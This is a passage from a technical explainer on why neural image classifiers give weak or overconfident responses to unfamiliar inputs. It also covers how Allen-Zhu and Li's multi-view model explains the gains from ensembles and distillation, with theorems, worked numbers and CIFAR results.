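The network has to learn to tell training inputs apart, but the labels can be meaningless. Even with random labels, the norm distinguishes pictures the network trained on from pictures it did not. For the norm to also distinguish familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones, the pictures within each class must have something in common.

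The plain norm also worked far less well at larger scale. Its AUROC was 92.4% for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 but only 58.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where its FPR95 was 95.2%. When Park and colleagues divided the norm by the number of active units, the ImageNet AUROC rose to 92.3%. Dividing can help when, for example, a familiar picture activates 20 units at strength 2 and an unfamiliar one activates 40 units at strength 1. Both have a norm of 40, but the active units respond twice as strongly to the familiar picture. On ImageNet, then, a "weak response" seems to mean weaker activity per active unit rather than less total activity.

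### Signal lost through the layers

If the signal from an unfamiliar input fades inside the network, the output has to come from somewhere else. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that it tends towards the best guess a network could make without looking at the input. They call this the optimal constant solution:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

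With cross-entropy loss, the optimal constant prediction matches the class frequencies in the training set. A network trained on 70 cats and 30 dogs would drift towards probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and one trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards 0.1 for each. This would account for the low maximum softmax probability (MSP) of many out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a separate classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The network's outputs tended to be closer to the optimal constant when the classifier could distinguish the two sets more easily.

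Their test sets mostly kept the training classes and changed the conditions, for example by replacing photographs with sketches, so the results bear more directly on covariate shift than on new classes. The results on a set of Amazon reviews are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers kept only OOD reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less certain about their mistakes anyway.

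Some of the networks predicted a number together with a variance expressing their uncertainty, and this variance rose as the inputs became less familiar. The rise fits outputs moving towards the optimal constant, which has a high variance. A simpler explanation would be that outputs shrink towards zero, but then the variance would have fallen.

Kang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in a four-layer network trained on MNIST and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. Each layer multiplies its incoming feature vector $\phi$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds constant offsets $b$. As the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, a smaller share of $\phi$ in the later layers lay along the directions that $W$ amplifies most. $W\phi$ also shrank in those layers, so the offsets made up more of the result. When the researchers set the features near the end of a network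 to zero, the remaining layers produced almost exactly the optimal constant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same trends for sketches and artistic renditions.

They also analysed a simplified case mathematically. It has two classes, inputs of length at most one, ReLU layers without offsets, an exponential loss, and gradient descent in infinitely small steps. One result gives a lower limit on the features of familiar inputs. If the layers above layer $j$ can multiply the length of a vector by at most $C_0$, then

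$$|f(x)| \le C_0\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the feature vector at layer $j$. A network that gives every training example an output of size at least $\gamma$ must therefore give it features of length at least $\gamma/C_0$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $C_0 = 2$, that is 0.5. The full result extends this to the average over new familiar inputs, with a correction that shrinks as the training set grows.

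For OOD inputs, the average output size has an upper limit instead. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent on such networks tends toward solutions with small weights, and that in deep, wide networks these solutions have weight matrices close to rank one, so each matrix passes on essentially one direction. Kang and colleagues prove that if a smaller network could already fit the data, the larger one converges in direction to a solution with one such direction per layer. If OOD features have an average component of at most $\varepsilon$ along that direction in any layer, the average output size is at most a constant times the sum of $\varepsilon$ and a remainder that depends on depth.

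The theorem assumes that OOD features miss the narrow direction. It does not prove that they usually do, though the measurements support this hypothesis. The bound is also useful only when the remainder is small. A further result shows that, in networks with a single offset at the output, the offset is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The offset therefore approximates the optimal constant if those examples have about the same class balance as the whole training set.

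The drift can be useful if the optimal constant is a cautious choice. In one experiment, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture correctly earned a reward of 1, classifying it wrongly earned −4, and abstaining earned 0. With ten equally common classes, naming any class without looking at the picture earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average. As the pictures became noisier, the predictions of a network trained to predict these rewards drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier cannot abstain, so it kept naming classes.

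Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to mislead the network, feature norms rose in every layer and the outputs moved away from the optimal constant. Blurring photographs of faces lowered the norm in a network trained to estimate age, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, raised it. The network also predicted higher ages for the noisier faces. The researchers suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. A very unfamiliar input can therefore still contain a lot of something the network has learned to respond to.

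### Missing familiarity or present novelty

The noisy faces illustrate a general explanation that Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*. They suggest that scores based on logits work because unfamiliar inputs lack the features a network has learned, not because the network detects anything new in them. On this view, a small feature norm suggests that few learned features are strongly active.

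The hypothesis predicts that a network will treat a photograph of a familiar dog beside an unknown animal as familiar, because the dog supplies all the expected features. It also predicts that the network will treat a new class as familiar if the class shares most of its features with a trained class. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this second failure the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to mistake new classes that closely resemble the training classes for familiar ones with high confidence.

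Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, propose an explanation based on the output layer, which they call the attenuation hypothesis. A feature that matters for recognizing birds may be irrelevant to trucks, so training leaves it with a small weight in the truck logit. This helps the network classify familiar inputs, but it also suppresses evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

For example, suppose a class has the weights 1, 1, 0.02 and 0.02. A typical member with the features 5, 4, 0 and 0 gets a logit of 9. An unfamiliar input with the features 5, 3.9, 6 and 7 gets about 9.2. Its last two features are far outside the normal range for the class, but together they add only 0.26 to the logit. Comparing the input with the average feature vector of the class would easily reveal them.

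In a large network trained on ImageNet, familiar images of one class had an average logit of 8.96, and unfamiliar images that the network assigned to the same class had 8.14. The difference is small partly because Rabinowitz and colleagues picked the unfamiliar images that the network classified most confidently. Their score measures how similar an input's features are to the averages for the predicted class, both before and after multiplication by the weights, and multiplies this similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score separated the two groups more clearly, averaging 0.65 for the familiar images and 0.37 for the unfamiliar ones.

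They argue that a good detector needs the features both before and after weighting. Their tests support the need for the unweighted features better than the need for the weighted ones. The score in the table combines how well a method classifies ImageNet pictures with how well it rejects unfamiliar ones, and higher is better. The unfamiliar pictures come from NINCO, a dataset built to exclude ImageNet classes.

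| Information compared with the class averages | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Unweighted features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
| Both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| Both, multiplied by the logit | 0.699 | 0.812 |

For ResNet-50, the unweighted features did almost as well alone as in combination. For Hiera-H, a newer transformer network, all four versions were nearly equal. The low figure for weighted features in ResNet-50 may also be partly due to poor classification, since that version chose the class by similarity instead of by the largest logit.

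### Where unfamiliar features end up

More recent measurements show that weak responses are common but depend on the network and on what is measured. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a two-unit feature layer so they could plot the features directly. With ordinary cross-entropy training, the features of SVHN house numbers gathered near the origin. The researchers also point out that the length of the logit vector is at most the feature norm times a constant, plus the length of the offsets. In the networks they checked, the offsets were small, so features near the origin produced small logits.

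A two-dimensional plot makes the effect easy to see but may also exaggerate it. Ten classes have to spread out around the origin like spokes, so the features of an image with mixed evidence can land in few places other than near the origin. A layer with 512 units leaves much more room for unfamiliar features to be long and point in unusual directions.

The difference between a network's features for familiar and unfamiliar inputs also depends on how the network summarises its activations. Many image networks compute each feature by averaging a unit's activation over all positions in the picture. Averaging can hide a strong response at a few positions. In a picture with 49 positions, a unit with activation 10 at two positions and zero elsewhere has the same average, about 0.41, as a unit with activation 0.41 everywhere, but their maxima are 10 and 0.41. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues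 (2026) compared the average with the maximum. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the difference between familiar pictures and pictures of textures was consistently larger for the maximum. In EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, the averages for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlapped heavily, while the maxima differed clearly.

In some newer networks, unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, the reverse of the expected order. Hassan and colleagues tested ASH and SCALE, two detection methods that rescale features according to their activations, on Swin-B, an image transformer trained on ImageNet. AUROCs over five OOD datasets averaged 16.5% for ASH and 28.5% for SCALE, which means both methods usually gave the unfamiliar image the higher score. The researchers attribute this to smoother activation functions and to layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector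 to a standard spread and so removes much of the difference in length. But Kang and colleagues saw the usual loss of signal in small networks with layer normalisation, so normalisation probably doesn't fully explain the reversal.

Rabinowitz and colleagues go further and argue that the feature norms of unfamiliar inputs follow no consistent pattern. Some studies found them smaller than those of familiar inputs, while the study that introduced PostMax, another detection method, found them larger. PostMax divides the largest logit by the feature norm, which should make detection worse if unfamiliar inputs always have smaller norms. Yet on Hiera-H with NINCO, it scored 0.784 on the measure in the table above, against 0.706 for MaxLogit. This is only indirect evidence that unfamiliar inputs have larger norms, since dividing by the norm also removes differences in norm among familiar inputs, which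 could itself improve the score.

A response can also be abnormal in its pattern rather than its strength. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, scaled each picture's feature values to add up to one, which removes differences in overall strength, and compared them with the average pattern for the same concept. They used 100 pictures per concept and two networks trained on ImageNet. The patterns for cats, dogs and cars stayed close to the average for their concept. The patterns for microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art that is not an ImageNet class, varied much more, and the networks gave these pictures many unrelated labels. The comparison does not rule out that pictures of the two unfamiliar concepts simply look more varied than pictures of cats or cars.

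### Multiplying an input by ten

The linear example compared inputs of equal length. Making the unfamiliar input ten times as long, $3u + 9.5v$, raises its response from 0.31 to 3.1, three times the familiar response. If the response is the difference between two logits, the confidence is 73% for the familiar input, 58% for the original unfamiliar input, and 96% for the enlarged one. Enlarging it a hundredfold raises the confidence to almost 100%.

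Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from constants, within each. If one multiplies an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits are $\alpha V x + a$, where $V$ and $a$ are the matrix and offsets for that region, and the difference between two of them is

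$$z_k - z_j = \alpha\,(V_k - V_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

If no two rows of $V$ are identical, the factor multiplying $\alpha$ is nonzero for almost every $x$. The gap between the largest logit and each of the others then grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, and the largest logit's softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant does not prevent this, because the gaps still grow without limit. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very mild and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

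The theorem rules out a general law that responses weaken with distance from the training data. Weak responses depend on an input having a normal size and pointing in the wrong directions. This is consistent with the results of Kang and colleagues, who limited inputs to a length of at most one in their proofs. Pixel values are also limited, so nobody can scale up a photograph's values indefinitely and still have a valid image.

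Other kinds of network behave differently. In a radial basis function network, each term of a logit shrinks as the input moves away from one training example $x_l$:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$$

Far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculated how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example, $K$ the number of classes, and $A$ the largest value of $\sum_l |\alpha_{jl} - \alpha_{kl}|$ for any two classes. Every probability lies within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

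$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+K\varepsilon)}$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, all probabilities lie between 9% and 11% once $r$ is at least 2.16.

Hein and colleagues proposed training ReLU networks on batches in which half the images are noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training pictures or drawing pixels at random and then smoothing the result. An extra term in the loss penalises high confidence on these images. Networks trained this way were still confident about some images very close to the noise. A stronger version therefore adjusts each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and penalises high confidence on the adjusted image instead.

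The stronger version greatly reduced confidence on noise and lowered it on unrelated image datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same. But the networks consist of ReLU layers, so the theorem still applies to them outside the range of valid images.

### Features unrelated to the label

In the linear example, the direction $v$ never appeared in the training data. Real training pictures also contain things unrelated to their labels, such as grass behind both cows and horses. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Feature Contamination* that ReLU networks can learn such features even though they don't help predict the label.

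In this model, each input is a combination of perpendicular features. Core features have opposite signs in the two classes, while background features have the same distribution in both and so carry no information about the label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. During training, many units become active for nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Examples of the class that activates a unit push its weights towards all the features they contain, including background features, while examples of the other class push its weights away from the features they contain.

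Suppose the background feature, grass, has an average strength of 0.5, and cows and horses are equally common. In a linear unit, which has no threshold, cows push the grass weight up by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and horses push it down by the same amount, so the weight doesn't change. In a ReLU unit, only examples that activate the unit push the weight. If the unit is active for all cows and 5% of horses, the net push is 0.25 − 0.0125 = 0.2375, so the unit learns to respond to grass as well as cows.

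Zhang, Zhao and colleagues show that these units end up putting similar total weight on background and core features, up to logarithmic factors, even with weight decay. In an otherwise identical linear network, the background weights stay close to zero. The linear example therefore underestimates the weight these units put on features that occur in the training data but aren't useful. It is still a fair guide for directions that are absent from the training data.

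Contamination can strengthen or weaken the response to an unfamiliar input. An unknown animal standing on grass may activate the unit for cows because of the grass alone. The theorem covers the opposite case, in which the core features stay the same but the background features change sign. The changed background lowers the activation of units that had learned the core features correctly, so the response is weak even though the input's class is familiar. The network then makes many errors on the shifted data, although its error on familiar data is close to zero.

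The proof covers only two classes and one hidden layer, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in deeper networks. They added red pixels, unrelated to the labels, around CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a ResNet on the modified pictures. Visualisations of what its units had learned differed clearly in colour from those of a network trained on the original pictures.

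## The multi-view data model: which class features a network learns

Feature contamination makes a network respond to things unrelated to the label, but training can also leave out features that identify the class. A photograph of a car usually contains headlights, wheels and windows, and a network that detects any one of these can classify most cars correctly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, built a model of such data, which they call multi-view. They gave each class two features and proved that an ordinarily trained network learns only one of them for almost every class. The feature it learns depends on the random initial weights, which therefore also affect which unfamiliar inputs the network will later respond to.

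Allen-Zhu and Li proposed the multi-view data model to explain why ensembles work. On CIFAR-100, averaging the outputs of ten ResNet-34 networks raises accuracy by about five percentage points, even though all ten have the same design and training data, fit the training images perfectly and do almost equally well on new ones. A single new network trained to match the averaged outputs, a technique called ensemble distillation, keeps part of the gain. One network can therefore represent a better solution than ordinary training finds.

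### A two-class example

Allen-Zhu and Li start with a thought experiment in which class 1 has the features $v_1$ and $v_2$, and class 2 has $v_3$ and $v_4$. The table gives the strength of each feature in examples of class 1. Class 2 follows the same pattern with the two pairs of features swapped.

| Share of class 1 | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Either $v_3$ or $v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
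| 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 80% are multi-view examples, and the other 20% are single-view. The weak feature from the wrong class stands for accidental resemblances, such as a headlight that looks a little like a cat's eye.

Suppose a network has learned $v_1$ and $v_3$. It can now classify all the multi-view training examples and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the training set. The loss on these examples soon becomes small, and because the gradient shrinks with the error, they almost stop affecting the weights. The remaining 10% contain only $v_2$ or only $v_4$ at full strength. These are too few for the network to learn $v_2$ and $v_4$ from, so it memorises the noise in each image instead. Training accuracy reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays at about 90% because new images contain different noise.

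### The data in full

The full model has $k$ classes. Each input consists of $P$ patches $x_1, \dots, x_P$, where a patch is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the pixels in a small square of an image. Class $j$ has two features, $v_{j,1}$ and $v_{j,2}$, which are directions in the space of patches. All $2k$ feature vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other.

An example of class $y$ contains both features of that class. It also contains each feature of every other class with probability $s/k$, where $s$ is at most $k^{0.2}$. With 100 classes and $s = 2$, that makes about four features from other classes. Each feature $v$ in the example occupies a few patches of its own, and such a patch has the form

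$$x_p = z_p\,v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'}\,v' + \xi_p$$

Here $z_p$ is the strength of the feature in that patch, the coefficients $\alpha_{p,v'}$ between 0 and $\gamma$ add faint traces of all the features, and $\xi_p$ is random Gaussian noise. All other patches contain only faint traces and noise. A feature's total weight in the example is the sum of $z_p$ over its patches.

| Feature | Total weight, multi-view example | Total weight, single-view example |
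|---|---|---|
| One feature of the correct class | At least 1 | At least 1 |
| The other feature of the correct class | At least 1 | About $\rho$ |
| Features of other classes | At most 0.4 | At most $\Gamma$ |

In the main version of the theorem, $\rho = k^{-0.01}$ and $\Gamma = 1/\text{polylog}(k)$, where $\text{polylog}(k)$ is some power of $\log k$. Both approach zero as the number of classes $k$ grows, and $\rho$ eventually becomes much smaller than $\Gamma$. A fraction $\mu$ of all examples is single-view. The training set has $N = k^{1.2}/\mu$ examples, so it includes an average of $k^{0.2}$ single-view examples per class.

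The faint traces make the problem too hard for a linear classifier, because it adds up everything and the traces can outweigh the signal. With $P = k^2$ patches and $\gamma = k^{-1.5}$, the traces of one feature can add up to $\gamma P = k^{0.5}$. For 100 classes that is 10, while a genuine feature has a weight of about 1.

### The network

The network has $m$ units for each class, and each unit has a weight vector $w_{i,r}$ that it applies to every patch. The logit for class $i$ is the sum of the responses of that class's units:

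$$F_i(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \phi(w_{i,r}\cdot x_p)$$

Applying the same weights to every patch makes this a convolutional network. Allen-Zhu and Li count it as having two layers, although the second one only adds. The function $\phi$ is a smoothed ReLU with a small threshold $\beta$:

$$\phi(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le 0 \\ \dfrac{z^q}{q\,\beta^{q-1}} & 0 \le z \le \beta \\ z - \left(1-\frac1q\right)\beta & z \ge \beta \end{cases}$$

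Above the threshold, the activation function rises in a straight line, like an ordinary ReLU. Below the threshold it is much flatter. There, with $q = 4$, the value used in the main theorems, an input ten times smaller gives an output 10,000 times smaller. The network can therefore respond to a few patches with a real feature while thousands of faint traces have little effect.

### How one feature wins

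Before training, each weight is a random number with variance $\sigma_0^2 = 1/k$. A unit's correlation with a feature, $w_{i,r}\cdot v_{i,\ell}$, is therefore also random and small, typically around 0.1 for 100 classes. Among the units for class $i$, one by chance has the largest correlation with the class's first feature, and one has the largest correlation with the second.

A gradient step changes a unit's weights in proportion to the slope of $\phi$ at its current input. Below the threshold this slope is $(z/\beta)^{q-1}$, so units that already respond more strongly also learn faster. For $\Lambda_i$, the largest correlation in class $i$, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that early in training

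$$\Lambda_i^{(t+1)} = \Lambda_i^{(t)} + \Theta\!\left(\frac{\eta}{k}\right)\phi'\!\left(\Lambda_i^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The division by $k$ reflects the fact that only one example in $k$ belongs to the class.

This kind of growth turns a small lead into a large one. Take $q = 3$, leave out the constants, and let each correlation grow at a rate equal to its own square. Then $dx/dt = x^2$, which has the solution

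$$\frac{1}{x(t)} = \frac{1}{x(0)} - t$$

Suppose the correlations with the first and second features start at 0.011 and 0.010. The first reaches 1 at $t = 90.9 - 1 = 89.9$. At that time the second satisfies $1/x = 100 - 89.9 = 10.1$, so it is about 0.1. The first correlation started 10% larger than the second and is now about ten times as large. Most of this gap opens late, since the first correlation takes 90% of the time to grow from 0.011 to 0.1.

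The outcome depends heavily on the power $q$. The starting values below are again 0.011 and 0.010.

| $q$ | Growth rate | Second correlation when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proportional to the correlation | 0.91 |
| 3 | Proportional to its square | 0.10 |
| 4 | Proportional to its cube | 0.024 |

With $q = 2$ the lead stays at 10% and both features grow. This is why the theorems require $q$ to be at least 3.

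Once the network responds strongly to the first feature, it classifies all the multi-view examples of the class correctly. Their loss falls, and the gradient that was strengthening the network's response to the second feature disappears. The proof shows that the correlation with the second feature is then still within a logarithmic factor of its random starting value. The same is true of most units, and only a small set whose correlations started close to the maximum learns anything about the class.

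One feature can be more prominent than the other. If headlights are consistently more visible than wheels, their correlation grows faster, and wheels win only if their initial correlation is sufficiently larger. Let $S$ be the average of $\sum_p z_p^q$ over the multi-view training examples, which measures how strongly a feature appears in them. A feature with half the $S$ of the other wins if its initial correlation is more than $2^{1/(q-2)}$ times as large, which is 1.41 times for $q = 4$. The less prominent feature therefore wins less often, but its chance of winning never becomes negligible.

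### How the network memorises the rest

Single-view examples that show mainly the losing feature still have a high loss. The network does not learn the feature from them, even though they contain it at full weight, because all units respond to it so weakly that they are again in the flat part of $\phi$, where the slope is tiny.

The same examples also contain a weak copy of the winning feature, with a total weight of about $\rho$. A unit that has learned this feature responds to the weak copy, and its slope is much steeper there than at the losing feature. With $q = 4$ and 100 classes, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the two slopes are $\rho^3 = 100^{-0.03} \approx 0.87$ and $\sigma_0^3 = 100^{-1.5} = 0.001$. The gradient step adds a multiple of the patch, including its random noise, to the unit's weights. After enough steps, the unit responds strongly to that patch's noise, and the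 network classifies the training example correctly.

In a high-dimensional space, the noise in one image is almost perpendicular to the noise in any other. Memorising one example therefore has almost no effect on the rest and does not help with new images. On a new single-view image with the losing feature, the weak copy of the winning feature has weight only about $\rho$. Features of other classes have weights up to a larger value, $\Gamma$, so one of those classes gets the highest logit.

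### Why an ensemble has both features

A network with different random initial weights may learn the other feature. If both are equally likely, the chance that ten networks all learn the same feature of a given class is $2 \times (1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.2%.

In the two-class example, suppose three of the ten networks have learned $v_2$ and six have learned $v_3$. A new image of class 1 contains $v_2$ at strength 1 and $v_3$ at strength 0.1. A network that has learned only $v_1$ and $v_3$ outputs 0 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 2, so it chooses the wrong class. The average over the ten networks is 0.3 for class 1 and 0.06 for class 2. The three networks that learned $v_2$ outweigh the others because a network without it outputs zero for class 1 and favors class 2 only weakly, if at all.

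Training the sum of ten networks as one large network does not have this effect. The large network has more units, but they share a single loss. Once some of them respond strongly to one feature of a class, the error falls for all of them and the response to the other feature stops growing. Separate training prevents this because each network is trained on its own loss.

### Copying the ensemble into one network

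Distillation lets a network keep learning from examples it already classifies correctly. Suppose a training image of class 1 contains both $v_1$ and $v_2$ at full strength and $v_4$ at 0.1. If the ensemble's members are evenly split between the features, its average outputs are 1 for class 1 and 0.05 for class 2. A single network that has learned $v_1$ and $v_3$ outputs 1 and 0, which already matches the ordinary label because that label names only class 1. But to match the ensemble, the network has to output 0.05 for class 2, and the only evidence for class 2 in this image is $v_4$.

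Half of all class 1 examples contain a trace of $v_4$, whereas only 10% of class 2 examples show $v_4$ alone. A picture of a car whose headlights look like cats' eyes can therefore help a network learn to recognize cats' eyes.

In the proof, the new network starts from fresh random weights and minimises the ordinary loss together with a second term. This term compares softened probabilities,

$$p_i^\tau = \frac{e^{\min\{\tau^2 F_i,\,1\}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\min\{\tau^2 F_j,\,1\}/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\log^2 k}$$

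and acts only where the new network gives a class a lower probability than the ensemble does. It can therefore add a missing response but does not push down responses that are larger than the ensemble's. The cap at 1 makes the analysis easier and is not part of ordinary distillation.

Self-distillation uses one network in place of the ensemble. A trained network $F$ continues training to match $G$, which has the same design but started from different random weights. For about half the classes, $G$ has learned the feature that $F$ lacks, so $F$'s remaining errors should fall by about half.

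### What the theorems guarantee

The test errors below are fractions of $\mu$, the share of single-view examples.

| Network | Test error |
|---|---|
| Single network | Between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ |
| Ensemble | At most $0.001\mu$ |
| Network distilled from the ensemble | At most $0.001\mu$ |
| Self-distilled network | At most $0.26\mu$ |

All four classify every training example correctly. If 2% of examples are single-view, a single network misclassifies about 1% of new examples, and the ensemble misclassifies at most 0.002%.

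The guarantees hold with a probability that approaches 1 as $k$ grows, under these conditions:

- The number of classes is sufficiently large.
- Each class has between $\text{polylog}(k)$ and $k$ units. The results for the ensemble and for its distillation use $\text{polylog}(k)$.
- The initial weights satisfy $\sigma_0^{q-2} = 1/k$, which gives a variance of $1/k$ for $q = 4$.
- The activation is the smoothed ReLU with $q \ge 3$.
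- The training set has about $k^{1.2}/\mu$ examples. Other sizes are possible, but single-view examples must remain rare enough.
- The learning rate is small, and training uses the whole dataset at every step.

The ensemble needs only $\text{polylog}(k)$ members. Self-distillation also requires that the two features of a class appear about equally strongly in multi-view examples. For distillation from an ensemble, the bound holds for at least 90% of the training steps.

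These results are about gradient descent starting from random weights and do not assume that the network has already learned a convenient set of features.

### Accuracy on CIFAR

Allen-Zhu and Li compared the predictions with real networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracies in percent. ResNet-28-2 has 28 layers and twice the standard width. The network in the last row uses the fixed-kernel approximation, so it learns no new features.

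| Network and dataset | Single | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained as one | Distilled from ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-28-2, CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Fixed-kernel ResNet-10-4, CIFAR-100 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 27.6 |

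With a fixed kernel, an ensemble helps because it combines ten sets of random features. Training all ten sets together helps more, and a single network cannot copy the result because it lacks the other nine sets. With ordinary networks, training all ten together helps less than ensembling them, and a single network can copy the ensemble's result. This is good evidence that ensembles of ordinary networks work by a different mechanism that involves learning features.

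The results match the theorems less closely in the details. Distillation should recover nearly all of the ensemble's gain, and self-distillation about half. Across the six networks that Allen-Zhu and Li tested on CIFAR-100, distillation recovered between 40% and 84%, with the widest networks at the top of the range, and self-distillation recovered between 29% and 70%. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) derives a simpler prediction from the multi-view hypothesis, that a student forced to learn extra features should be more accurate than the same network trained from scratch. All six networks fit this prediction.

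Two further measurements fit the model well. Single networks that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.43 percentage points. If distilled networks already have most of the features, averaging them should raise accuracy only slightly. An ensemble of ten distilled ResNet-28-2 networks reached 80.4% on CIFAR-100, 1.4 points above its members, whereas the original ensemble was 4.8 points above its members.

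### Are real images multi-view?

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions and labeled by another network. With the best network design for each dataset, the ensemble never beat the best of ten single networks by as much as one percentage point, even when some of the labels were wrong. Different random starts alone therefore don't explain why ensembles do better on CIFAR, and something about the structure of its images must matter. The experiment doesn't establish that multi-view structure is the cause, since photographs differ from Gaussian noise in many other ways.

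In a more direct test, the researchers froze the early layers of a network and trained new later layers on only one eighth of the channels, the separate activation maps that a layer produces. In one version of ResNet-28-4 with 64 channels, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 79.1% to 76.9%. Many images evidently contain enough information for a network to identify the class from any of several different subsets of channels.

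In a version of ResNet-28-2, also with 64 channels, the single networks dropped further, from 76.1% to 69.2%, but an ensemble of eight fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Allen-Zhu and Li consider this strong evidence that ensembles collect missing views. However, each of the eight networks received a different eighth of the channels, so together they received all 64. When every network received the same eight averages of channels, the single networks did about as well as before (68.9%), but the ensemble reached only 72.9%. Most of the recovery came from giving the networks different inputs. The experiment supports the claim that images contain several useful features, but not the claim that random initial weights make networks learn different ones.

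The researchers support that second claim with heat maps of car pictures, which show ten ResNet-34 networks relying on different parts of the car. These are examples, not a systematic count. Xu and colleagues found that a linear map could predict one network's features from another's quite accurately. This seems to count against the claim, but it is weaker evidence than it appears, because headlights and wheels occur together in multi-view images, so a map from a headlight unit to a wheel unit would also work well on most pictures. The two networks would differ mainly on single-view images, and averaging over all test images largely hides that difference.

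### Assumptions that matter

When two features are perpendicular, learning one has no effect on the response to the other. Allen-Zhu and Li note that their proof extends to nearly perpendicular features, but the conclusion would weaken if the features overlapped heavily. If the two feature vectors of a class had a dot product of 0.5, a unit that had learned the first would also respond to the second at half strength, and the network could correctly classify many of the single-view examples that it misclassifies under the theorem's assumptions.

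Patches are a milder assumption, since a feature can appear anywhere in the image and the model's input can be the output of an earlier layer. But the model assumes that each feature is already a direction in that input, so the proof does not cover how a deep network builds a wheel detector from edges and curves.

The proof depends on the smoothed activation. An ordinary ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input, so in this two-layer network a slightly larger correlation would not grow faster in the way the proof requires. Deeper networks have another source of accelerating growth, because the gradient for one layer's weights contains the weights of the other layers as factors. A slightly larger correlation may therefore also grow faster in deeper networks with ordinary ReLUs, but the theorem does not establish this.

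"Sufficiently large" can also mean very large, because the argument needs $\rho$ to be smaller than $\Gamma$. If $\Gamma$ were $1/\ln k$, the choice $\rho = k^{-0.01}$ would satisfy this only with more than $10^{280}$ classes. The appendix also allows $\rho = k^{-0.2}$, but that would still require about 330,000 classes. The thought experiment makes the mechanism plausible for ten or a hundred classes, but the formal guarantee does not cover datasets with so few.

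### Other ways to learn both features

Under this model, a training method could help by keeping the second feature useful after the network has learned the first. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest, without proving it, that random cropping may do this, since a crop that removes the headlights leaves only the wheels to identify the car. Their CIFAR networks were already trained with random crops and with cutout, which blanks out part of the picture, yet combining them into ensembles still improved results by three to five points on CIFAR-100. If that improvement comes from features the individual networks missed, cropping and cutout recover only some of those features.

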